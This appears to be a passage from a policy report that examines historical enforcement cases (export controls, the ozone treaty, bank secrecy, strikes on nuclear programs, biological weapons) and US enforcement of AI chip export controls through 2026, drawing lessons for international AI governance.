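At a special meeting in July 1987, CoCom's members agreed to cooperate more closely on licensing and enforcement. Meanwhile, Norwegian police investigating the case reported that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Staff of a US Senate committee demanded that those firms' governments investigate too. Yet the sanctions of 1988 targeted only Toshiba and Kongsberg,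 the companies whose governments had done the most to expose and punish them. A government that expects such treatment may prefer to keep its own violations quiet.

### The ozone layer

Companies once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Oregon banned CFC spray cans in June 1975, and the manufacturer Johnson Wax announced that month that it would stop using CFCs, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. The federal government banned nearly all CFC aerosols in 1978.

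The ban cost American chemical companies a large market, but makers of spray cans had cheap substitutes. Because this first step cost so little overall, it was a weak signal of how much the United States would sacrifice for the ozone layer. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community, which had larger producers to protect, adopted only a 30% cut in aerosol use and a limit on production capacity that still allowed its factories to increase output. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* later reported that world production dipped after the American ban and was climbing again by the early 1980s.

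When governments began to negotiate an ozone treaty, each side wanted a rule that it already met. The United States and its partners proposed a worldwide aerosol ban, and the Europeans proposed a limit on production capacity. The United States also had less to offer because of its earlier domestic ban, which is the bargaining disadvantage of early action that Hoel described. In a report for the US energy secretary, Pacific Northwest Laboratory pointed out that other countries could meet the treaty's early cuts just by restricting aerosols, which the United States had already done.

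Two threats then changed the negotiations. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency, and the settlement required the agency to decide whether to regulate the remaining domestic uses of CFCs. In early 1987, senators introduced bills that would have cut American use and restricted imports from countries without similar controls. Foreign producers therefore risked losing American customers with or without a treaty. Some European officials believed that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to help sell them.

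That suspicion focused on DuPont, which had invented CFCs and supplied about a quarter of the world market. DuPont later said in a position statement that it had opposed further regulation in the late 1970s and early 1980s because it thought there was time to finish the research. Smith (1998) describes how the company led industry opposition in those years and then, from 1986 to 1988, lobbied for a binding agreement with deeper cuts than governments had planned. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study, is much more critical and quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that "there is no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

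The two accounts can be reconciled. Like the American exporters under the bribery law, DuPont could oppose a rule that bound only itself and still want one that also bound its foreign rivals. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) argues that the threat of domestic regulation mattered, along with the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica and DuPont's own economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont and a few other producers could expect a treaty to create a new and more profitable market for substitutes. If Maxwell and Briscoe are right, the cynical Europeans were more mistaken about the government's motives than about DuPont's.

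DuPont's last step followed new science more closely than any act of enforcement. In early March 1988, its chairman said the company had no plan to stop making CFCs, which brought in $600 million a year. Three weeks later, after a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs. Glas, a DuPont official, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company also urged all nations to ratify the treaty faster.

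Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Members also had to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries outside the treaty. A company could not escape the limits by moving its factory to a country that refused to join, because it would lose its customers in member countries.

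A ban on trade with non-members works only if enough countries already belong. Suppose a country would lose 3 by joining, and its trade in the restricted goods with the whole world is worth 10. If members account for 20% of that trade, the country would lose only 2 by staying out, so it stays out. If they account for 40%, it would lose 4, so it joins, and the next country then has more to lose by staying out. The Montreal Protocol therefore did not take effect until countries with at least two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

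Nobody can say how much the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members achieved, because almost every country joined and members rarely had to use them. China and India held out until members created a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Both had large home markets and modest CFC exports, so they had less to fear from exclusion than other countries did and needed financial help as well as the threat of a penalty to join.

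The 1978 ban also produced little for nine years, which anyone crediting American enforcement would have to explain. By 1987 the ozone hole had made the danger visible, and producers were closer to having substitutes. Falkner argues in a 2005 chapter on business and the ozone layer that company strategy and technical change shaped the rules as much as governments did. American enforcement probably affected the treaty's timing and content, particularly the trade rule, but it seems less likely that it would have produced the treaty if substitutes had remained expensive.

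### Bank secrecy

Since 1934, Swiss law had made it a crime for a banker to reveal a customer's affairs. Switzerland would help foreign investigators with tax fraud but not with ordinary tax evasion, which was not a crime under Swiss law. Other governments had complained about this for decades.

The United States broke Swiss bank secrecy by prosecuting a bank. In February 2009 UBS, the largest Swiss bank, admitted helping American customers hide accounts from the tax authorities. It paid $780 million and handed over the names of a few hundred customers. The Justice Department sued the next day for information on up to 52,000 more accounts, and in August the two governments settled on about 4,450.

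The Swiss authorities said openly that their financial regulator ordered the first handover because it feared an American indictment would destroy UBS, which the state had rescued four months earlier, and badly damage the Swiss economy. The regulator had to judge what American prosecutors could and would do, but not whether the United States was committed to a fair international tax system.

In March 2009, Switzerland, Austria and Luxembourg agreed to share information on request in cases of tax evasion. They had several reasons besides the UBS case. Leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, were to meet in London on April 2 and were threatening to blacklist uncooperative countries. The financial crisis had left governments short of revenue, and Germany had bought records stolen from a Liechtenstein bank the year before. At the summit, the G20 declared that the era of banking secrecy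 was over.

Sharing on request was a small concession, because a tax office had to suspect a particular person before it could ask. The United States went much further in March 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires banks everywhere to report accounts that belong to Americans. A bank that refuses loses 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States, such as interest and dividends. No large bank could afford that. A bank that collects $100 million a year in such payments would lose $30 million of it by refusing, even if it had only a handful of American customers.

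Banks in many countries would have broken local privacy laws by complying, so their governments negotiated agreements with the United States. Under the most common type, banks report to their own government, which passes the data to the United States. More than a hundred governments have made such agreements.

In April 2013 Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain announced that they would copy the American system and exchange account data with one another. The OECD published a global version, the Common Reporting Standard, in 2014, and the first exchanges took place in 2017. Switzerland began exchanging data a year later. Tax offices in more than a hundred countries and territories now automatically receive data on their residents' foreign accounts every year.

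FATCA contributed to this in two ways that had little to do with signaling. Banks had already paid for systems to identify foreign customers, so reporting on customers from other countries cost them less. European Union law also required any member that cooperated more fully on tax with an outside country to offer other members the same cooperation. Once Luxembourg and Austria had agreed to help the United States, they had little basis for refusing the same help to Germany.

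The United States never joined the exchange. Under many of its FATCA agreements it sends back some data, mainly on interest and other income, but usually not account balances or the names of the people behind shell companies. It promised in those agreements to work toward equal exchange. The Obama administration asked Congress for the legal powers to do this, but Congress did not grant them. As a result, a foreigner may now find it easier to hide money from their home tax office in an American account than in a Swiss one.

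Other governments adopted the bank reporting rule even though the United States, which had forced it on them, declined to apply it fully to its own banks. The rule still helped them because a tax office can use account data even if some countries don't take part. France learns about French taxpayers' accounts in Switzerland even if it learns little about those in Miami. A cap on AI training offers no comparable benefit to a government that adopts it while the leading country keeps advancing without one. The bank secrecy case is therefore a good precedent for reporting rules, such as a duty on data centers to identify their largest customers, but a poor one for limits on what companies may build.

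### Does market power explain the outcomes?

| Case | Who paid most | What best explains the followers | Where the pressure failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Britain, by leaving the trade | Naval coercion, once Brazil's government was strong enough to act | France and the United States resisted searches |
| Submarine technology | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg | Fear of losing the American market | Japan denied the second accusation |
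| Ozone layer | CFC producers and users | Cheaper substitutes, new science and the threat to trade | Most producers did not copy the 1978 ban |
| Bank secrecy | Foreign banks and their customers | Fear of losing access to American finance | The United States did not reciprocate |

Access to a large market was decisive for the Swiss banks and probably for Toshiba, but it mattered less in the ozone case. It also failed to stop the slave trade to Brazil, which grew in the 1840s even though Britain supplied about half of Brazil's imports and most of its foreign loans. Stopping it took the British navy.

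Market power also can't explain the timing. The American market was about as important to Japan in December 1986, when Tokyo rejected the evidence, as it was in April 1987, when police raided Toshiba Machine. Swiss banks needed dollars in 1999 as well as in 2009. By the later date in each case, the Japanese and the Swiss had become more convinced that the United States would use a power it already had. So even where coercion explains the result, beliefs about American resolve are part of the explanation. The simplest reading is that a government needs both the power to hurt others and a record or a law that makes them expect it to use that power.

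The cases are much less encouraging about restraint. Britain began with rules against its own slave trade, an enormous sacrifice, but its main rivals still suspected its motives. In the ozone case, the United States began with rules against its own industry, which required little sacrifice and persuaded a few countries that already shared the concern. No major rival in either case gave up something valuable because the first country had. DuPont's history suggests that strict rules at home can have a more modest benefit, by giving a leading company a reason to want the same rules abroad.

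These cases are also famous because wider rules followed. Kaufmann and Pape say they chose the British campaign because it was the most expensive moral effort in modern history. A sample chosen this way will overstate how often enforcement works. Suppose governments have acted first 40 times, 30 of them with a large market behind them, and others followed in eight of those 30 cases and in none of the other ten. Someone who studied only the eight successes would find a large market every time and conclude that market power works, even though it had failed in 22 of 30 attempts.

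Many attempts at enforcement have failed. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. The British, French, Italian and West German governments told their companies to honor the contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. Five years later the same administration succeeded in the Toshiba case, with a similar purpose and comparable market power. The difference was that Toshiba had broken a rule Japan had already accepted, while the Europeans had never agreed to give up the pipeline.

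The European Union had a similar experience in 2012, when it began charging foreign airlines for their carbon emissions on flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to comply, the US Congress passed a law letting the government forbid American airlines from taking part, and the EU suspended the charge on those flights within the year. The EU had one of the largest aviation markets in the world, but it was confronting several large powers at once, none of which had agreed to the rule.

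## Historical cases: force and interdiction against weapons programs

European governments defied Reagan's pipeline sanctions and China told its airlines to ignore the EU's carbon charge, but no government can ignore an air strike. Even so, a strike may not strengthen the rule it is meant to enforce, because the target can respond by hiding its program or working on it harder.

Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons. Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members other than the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities.

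### Israel and the Osirak reactor

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and the IAEA, which inspected the site, had reported no breach. Israel, which had never joined the treaty, called the attack self-defense. It argued that the reactor served a secret weapons program and that bombing it later, once it was running, could have caused a meltdown.

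The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487. The council called the attack a clear violation of the UN Charter, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and asked Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, which Israel did not do. The United States withheld some fighter jets from Israel for about two months and then delivered them. Council members gave up almost nothing by condemning the attack, so the condemnation was weak evidence that they would punish the next one.

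The raid destroyed the reactor and so succeeded by Israel's own measure, but the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* suggests that it may still have been a strategic failure for Israel's long-term security. The main reason to think so comes from *Revisiting Osirak*, where Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist". The attack also forced Iraq onto uranium enrichment, a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite much waste, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

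Osirak was also a poor way to get a bomb. It was not well equipped to make plutonium, and if Iraq had diverted any, France would probably have stopped supplying fuel. The attack therefore replaced a program that foreigners could watch with a secret one. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared facilities throughout the 1980s and missed it.

Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no replacement for Osirak when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that a nuclear-armed Iraq might have been impossible to expel. This is a serious argument, but it depends on what Iraq would have done with an undamaged reactor, which nobody knows. It also depends on luck, in that the delay caused by the raid proved valuable because Saddam Hussein started a war and lost it.

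The 1991 Gulf War is the better precedent for force. The Security Council authorized it to free Kuwait, and Iraq accepted a ceasefire that required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. Inspectors with unusually broad powers found Iraq's secret enrichment program within months and dismantled it. The discovery embarrassed the IAEA, and in 1997 its members agreed on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors see much more than a country's declared facilities. The nonproliferation regime came out of the Iraqi episode stronger, mostly because of what inspectors found after the war.

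### Centrifuge parts for Libya

In October 2003 a German-owned freighter, the BBC China, was on its way to Libya with parts for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts for the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. American and British intelligence agencies had tracked the shipment. At the German government's request, the owner sent the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the containers. Two months later Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

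American officials presented the BBC China seizure as a success for the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President Bush had launched that May with ten other governments. Some officials have since said that the operation was a separate effort that would have happened anyway. The initiative's members promise to stop shipments of weapons materials, but it gives them no new legal powers, so they rely on their own laws and on permission from owners and flag states. Britain's search treaties against the slave trade also relied on consent. Over a hundred governments have endorsed the initiative, but not China, which doubts that it is legal.

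The seizure required little of the United States, so it was weak evidence of American resolve. It did show Libya that its secret nuclear program had been discovered. Libya had already approached Britain about its weapons in March 2003, so the seizure can't explain why the talks began. But Libya was still buying centrifuge parts seven months later, and the seizure may well explain why it disclosed the nuclear program during the talks.

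There are several rival explanations for Libya's decision as a whole. Bush administration officials credited the invasion of Iraq, which began in the same month that Libya made its approach. Former officials who had dealt with Libya earlier pointed out that it had already offered to discuss its weapons in 1999, when the United States cared more about the Lockerbie airliner bombing. By then years of sanctions had damaged the Libyan economy. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argued that pressure succeeded because the United States and Britain also credibly assured Libya that they wanted to change its policy, not its regime. This account is the most convincing because force and sanctions were both available in the 1980s but achieved much less then.

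Officials also used the Khan network to argue for a wider rule. In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to private groups and to control exports of the materials. Bush had called for such a resolution in September 2003, before the BBC China was seized, so the seizure did not inspire it. But the case illustrated the gap in national laws, since Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law controlling such exports until 2010. The resolution binds countries that never negotiated it, but the committee that reviews their reports can't punish anyone.

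In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade, and Iran's supreme leader mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. When an American official proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korea angrily rejected it. Iran and North Korea had reasons to say these things whether or not Libya influenced their decisions. North Korea had tested its first bomb in 2006, so Gaddafi's fall could at most have confirmed a decision it had already made.

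Muammar Gaddafi's fall made later disarmament offers less attractive. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance of attack if it keeps its program and a 10% chance if it disarms, so disarming cuts the risk by 40 percentage points. If Libya's experience raises the second estimate to 30%, disarming cuts the risk by only 20 points. The threat of attack is then half as persuasive, even though the government's view of American resolve has not changed.

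### Iran since June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the board cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13 but had to cancel because Israel started bombing Iran that day. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on June 22.

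President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, estimated that they had delayed it by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. But the IAEA estimated that Iran also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. The Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that this stockpile had likely survived. A strike on an AI data center could similarly destroy the chips while copies of the trained model survived elsewhere.

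The inspectors lost access in two steps, as the IAEA's reports show.

| Period | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
| Before June 13, 2025 | Declared nuclear facilities, but not centrifuge workshops, which Iran had closed to them in 2021 |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, and none of the nine that Iran or the IAEA listed as attacked |
| Since February 28, 2026 | Only the Bushehr nuclear power plant |

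The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. By December 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for almost 18 months. It had seen vehicles moving regularly near the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the material. In November it told member states that it was "increasingly concerned" about an Iranian enrichment plant that it had not inspected and whose exact location it still did not know, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

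Iran had begun to restore some access for inspectors after the first strikes. In September 2025 it agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but it canceled that agreement on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against it. UN sanctions had also returned in September under a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal, and Iran called them void. So Iran was defying both military force and penalties based on earlier agreements, although its reactions to the two are hard to separate by that point.

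The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) quotes a February 2026 letter in which Iran said that, while threats continued, normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", but that removing the threats would make cooperation possible. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied the next day that Iran could not make its obligations conditional on the removal of threats. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, two days after a round of American-Iranian talks that Grossi had attended. Technical talks were due to start in Vienna the following week.

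The attacks left little doubt about American resolve but badly damaged assurance, because Iran had twice come under attack during negotiations. In June the two governments reached an initial deal to end the war, and AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that it called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. By late November talks had stalled over the stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

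Iran has not left the NPT. A member may withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to do so in March 2026 (Flatoff, 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*). Another lawmaker submitted an urgent proposal in September. According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate, a member of parliament's national security committee responded that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal and that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. Iran has threatened to leave several times since 2004, so the threat alone is weak evidence of its plans. For now, it can keep inspectors away from most of its facilities without leaving the treaty.

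Governments disagree about who damaged the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). At the November board meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador said that blaming his country reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The same dispute had contributed to the failure of the NPT review conference in May, the third in a row to end without agreement. Oliver Meier reported in the October 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today* that neither Iran nor the United States would compromise on how the final document should treat Iran's program and the attacks on it. Meier thinks the dispute hid older problems, including the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm.

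The scholar Sina Azodi warned in ExchangeMonitor's *Iran NPT exit could spur regional proliferation, scholar warns* (2026) that an Iranian withdrawal from the NPT could lead neighboring countries to reconsider their own membership. None of those countries had left the treaty by December 2026.

### Giving up biological weapons

The United States once tried the opposite approach with biological weapons. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the country would give them up regardless of what others did. It destroyed its stockpile over the next few years and kept only defensive research.

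In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand to negotiate on biological and chemical weapons together, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Members promised never to develop or stockpile biological weapons. The convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its program. From the early 1970s it built a network of institutes and factories, much of it under a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. The outside world learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in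 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

Nixon's decision gave up a working arsenal and the factories that supplied it, but his advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent. A government with no interest in wider restraint might have made the same choice, which weakened the signal. Soviet officials seem not to have believed it in any case. According to former participants in the Soviet program, they assumed the Americans were continuing in secret.

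American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. In the same period, the FBI and the US Army were feeding the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later argued that some of it suggested a secret biological program. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped.

The Soviet biological weapons program was already decades old when the United States renounced such weapons, so the renunciation didn't cause the Soviet Union to cheat. Nearly every country has now joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and the American example probably helped bring it about. But the Soviet Union, the rival whose restraint mattered most, kept its weapons after joining. A government that halted a kind of AI training and accepted a rival's unverified promise to do the same would be taking a similar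 risk, with fewer other protections if the rival cheated.

### Does force uphold a rule or undermine it?

Most of these governments had accepted a rule against the weapons. The cases differed in whether anyone had established a breach and whether anyone had agreed to the penalty beforehand.

| Case | Who established a breach? | Basis for the action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Nobody | Israel's claim of self-defense | A secret Iraqi program |
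| Iraq after 1991 | UN and IAEA inspectors | Ceasefire terms that Iraq had accepted | Inspectors dismantled the program |
| BBC China, 2003 | Intelligence agencies, then a search | Consent of the ship's owner | Libya disarmed |
| Iran, 2025–26 | The IAEA's board | No Security Council authorization | Inspectors lost track of the uranium |
| Soviet biological weapons | Nobody, until after the Cold War began to end | No penalty | A larger secret program |

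Iraq is the most useful comparison because the same government faced both kinds of force. It responded to the unauthorized raid by building a secret program, and it lost that program under terms it had signed. But it signed them after a crushing defeat and under severe sanctions, so the pressure was also much greater the second time. Iran is harder to fit into a simple rule. It had broken an agreement, as the IAEA's board had said the day before the bombing, but the board had called on Iran to remedy the breach and had not authorized an attack. IAEA members had also resolved in 1985 and 1990 that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law.

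People who defend such strikes argue that a rule without a final penalty protects cheaters. A government can stay in the NPT, learn to enrich uranium under inspection, and leave when it is ready. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and nobody stopped it. A strike can also discourage governments that are still considering a program. A study of the countries that were bombed would miss this effect, just as studies of imposed sanctions miss the governments that the threat of sanctions deterred. Their best example is Syria, where Israel destroyed a secret reactor in 2007 and there is no public evidence that the government built another.

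Critics reply that strikes lead governments to hide their programs. Suppose a program is worth 10 to a government if it survives, and hiding it reduces that value by 4. Suppose also that a hidden facility is safe, which is roughly what Iraq found in the 1980s. If the government sees a 20% chance that someone will bomb an open facility, keeping it open is worth 8 and hiding it is worth 6. At a 60% chance, keeping it open is worth only 4, so the government hides it. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that driving a program underground can give the attacker a false sense of security.

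The statistics weakly support the critics. In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics studied countries that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012, and recorded whether they expanded or cut back their facilities for making weapons material in the following year. They expanded them in 23% of cases with an explicit military threat and 14% of cases without one. Petrovics suggests that a threat signals the sender's hostility, which gives the target another reason to want the bomb. Countries cut back their facilities in 12% of cases with a nuclear cooperation agreement and 5% of cases without one.

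The 23% represents six expansions in only 26 cases, and at the lower rate there would have been about four. Governments also tend to threaten countries whose programs are already growing, and to sign cooperation agreements with those ready to compromise. Air strikes on nuclear facilities are rarer still, so nobody can estimate their average effect with much confidence.

The damage to inspections in Iran is easier to see, and it matters most for proposals to sabotage rival AI projects. An AI agreement with inspections would probably require governments to disclose where their largest data centers are and what runs in them, information that would also help an attacker choose targets. Iran International's *Iran says no plan to leave Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports that after the June 2025 strikes, the head of Iran's nuclear agency complained that the IAEA had not guaranteed that it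 would protect sensitive information about the country's nuclear industry. A government that expects an attack has a reason to refuse inspectors even if it is keeping the agreement, and its rivals will then find it hard to tell whether it is hiding a violation or protecting a site from attack.

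## Enforcement of controls on AI chips

The United States tries to keep advanced AI chips from China by licensing exports and punishing people who evade the licenses. This is the largest body of AI enforcement, and it resembles the way other governments kept centrifuge parts from Libya by having a ship diverted to Italy. But China never agreed to go without the chips, so the closest precedent is Reagan's failed pipeline sanctions rather than the Toshiba case.

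### The rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. In October 2022 it began requiring licenses to send China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A year later it extended the rule to chips that companies had redesigned to escape it, and in December 2024 to the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration has since begun to license two Nvidia chips that had been restricted, first the H20 and then the much stronger H200. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licenses for the most advanced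 chips, though officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

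The rule also covers rented computing power. Suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies remote use of a significant amount of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H200 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt.

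Some chip sales to China are legal. AsiaOne reported that Washington has approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charges a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States. Each buyer may purchase up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

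Few of Nvidia's H200 chips have reached China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August China let the first large buyers import chips under its own licenses. By November several internet companies had about 10,000 each, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

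### Prosecutions since 2025

The Justice Department has brought at least five cases since August 2025 over Nvidia chips or servers allegedly bound for China. The table gives the prosecutors' figures, most of which no court has tested.

| Case | First charges made public | Goods involved | Pleas and arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Two people arrested |
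| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 400 A100 chips, with $3.9 million in payments from China | Four people charged |
| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | Chips worth $160 million, some of which agents stopped | The company and its owner pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro servers, New York | March 2026 | Servers worth $2.5 billion, of which $510 million worth reached China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
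| Earthmade Computer, California | October 2026 | Servers worth more than $300 million | Owner arrested |

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes much the same route in four cases, with front companies, false paperwork and a stop in Southeast Asia. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) counts 14 defendants in five prosecutions. Some of the defendants have pleaded guilty or received judgments, and in one case the court excluded key evidence.

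The Super Micro case is the largest. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker, along with Steven Chang, a former manager of its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a contractor. BIS describes the case as a conspiracy to export $2.5 billion of servers to China, but according to Dennis, a company in Southeast Asia bought that amount and forwarded only $510 million of it to China. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, then $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips, five times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

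Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), and is due for sentencing in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan, out of reach of American police.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Sam Shao, to the case. They allege that he financed servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and for its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The Justice Department also said that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems (The Korea Times, 2026, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*). Neither Nvidia nor Super Micro is a defendant.

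Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, was arrested on October 1, 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced three counts against him, and an FBI official said he had sold the technology to the Chinese government. So far, these allegations have not been proven in court.

Official totals make enforcement of AI chip controls look more extensive than it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, and 65 convictions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. But its list of convictions includes people who sent guns to Mexico or aircraft parts to Venezuela, and people who submitted false export papers for stolen cars. A foreign official who wanted to know how seriously the US government takes AI chip controls would have to go through the list case by case.

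### Fines and the enforcement budget

The largest corporate penalties concern tools for making chips. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip design software, agreed to plead guilty over exports to a Chinese military university and paid BIS $95 million as part of a larger settlement. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for shipping chipmaking equipment to a restricted Chinese company without a license.

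In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told a House committee that total penalties had grown from an "anemic" $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase is much smaller when measured from 2023, when BIS fined Seagate, a maker of hard drives, $300 million over sales to Huawei, still its largest stand-alone penalty.

Applied Materials paid the maximum legal fine, which is twice the value of the goods. If an exporter keeps 40% of the price as profit, a fine of that size deters it only when the chance of paying is above 20%. The fine was less than 1% of Applied Materials' annual revenue. BIS also imposed a three-year ban on the company's exports but suspended it, and the Justice Department and the SEC closed their own investigations without action, according to Tom's Hardware. An active ban would have been a far stronger signal because it would have severely harmed one of the most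 important companies in the American chip industry, while the penalty BIS chose did the United States almost no harm.

The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026. Kessler asked Congress for $301 million and 669 positions in 2027, including 65 officers abroad instead of 25, and said his staff had more cases than they could handle. The administration requested $450 million for BIS as a whole, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. The bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide BIS with $414.2 million.

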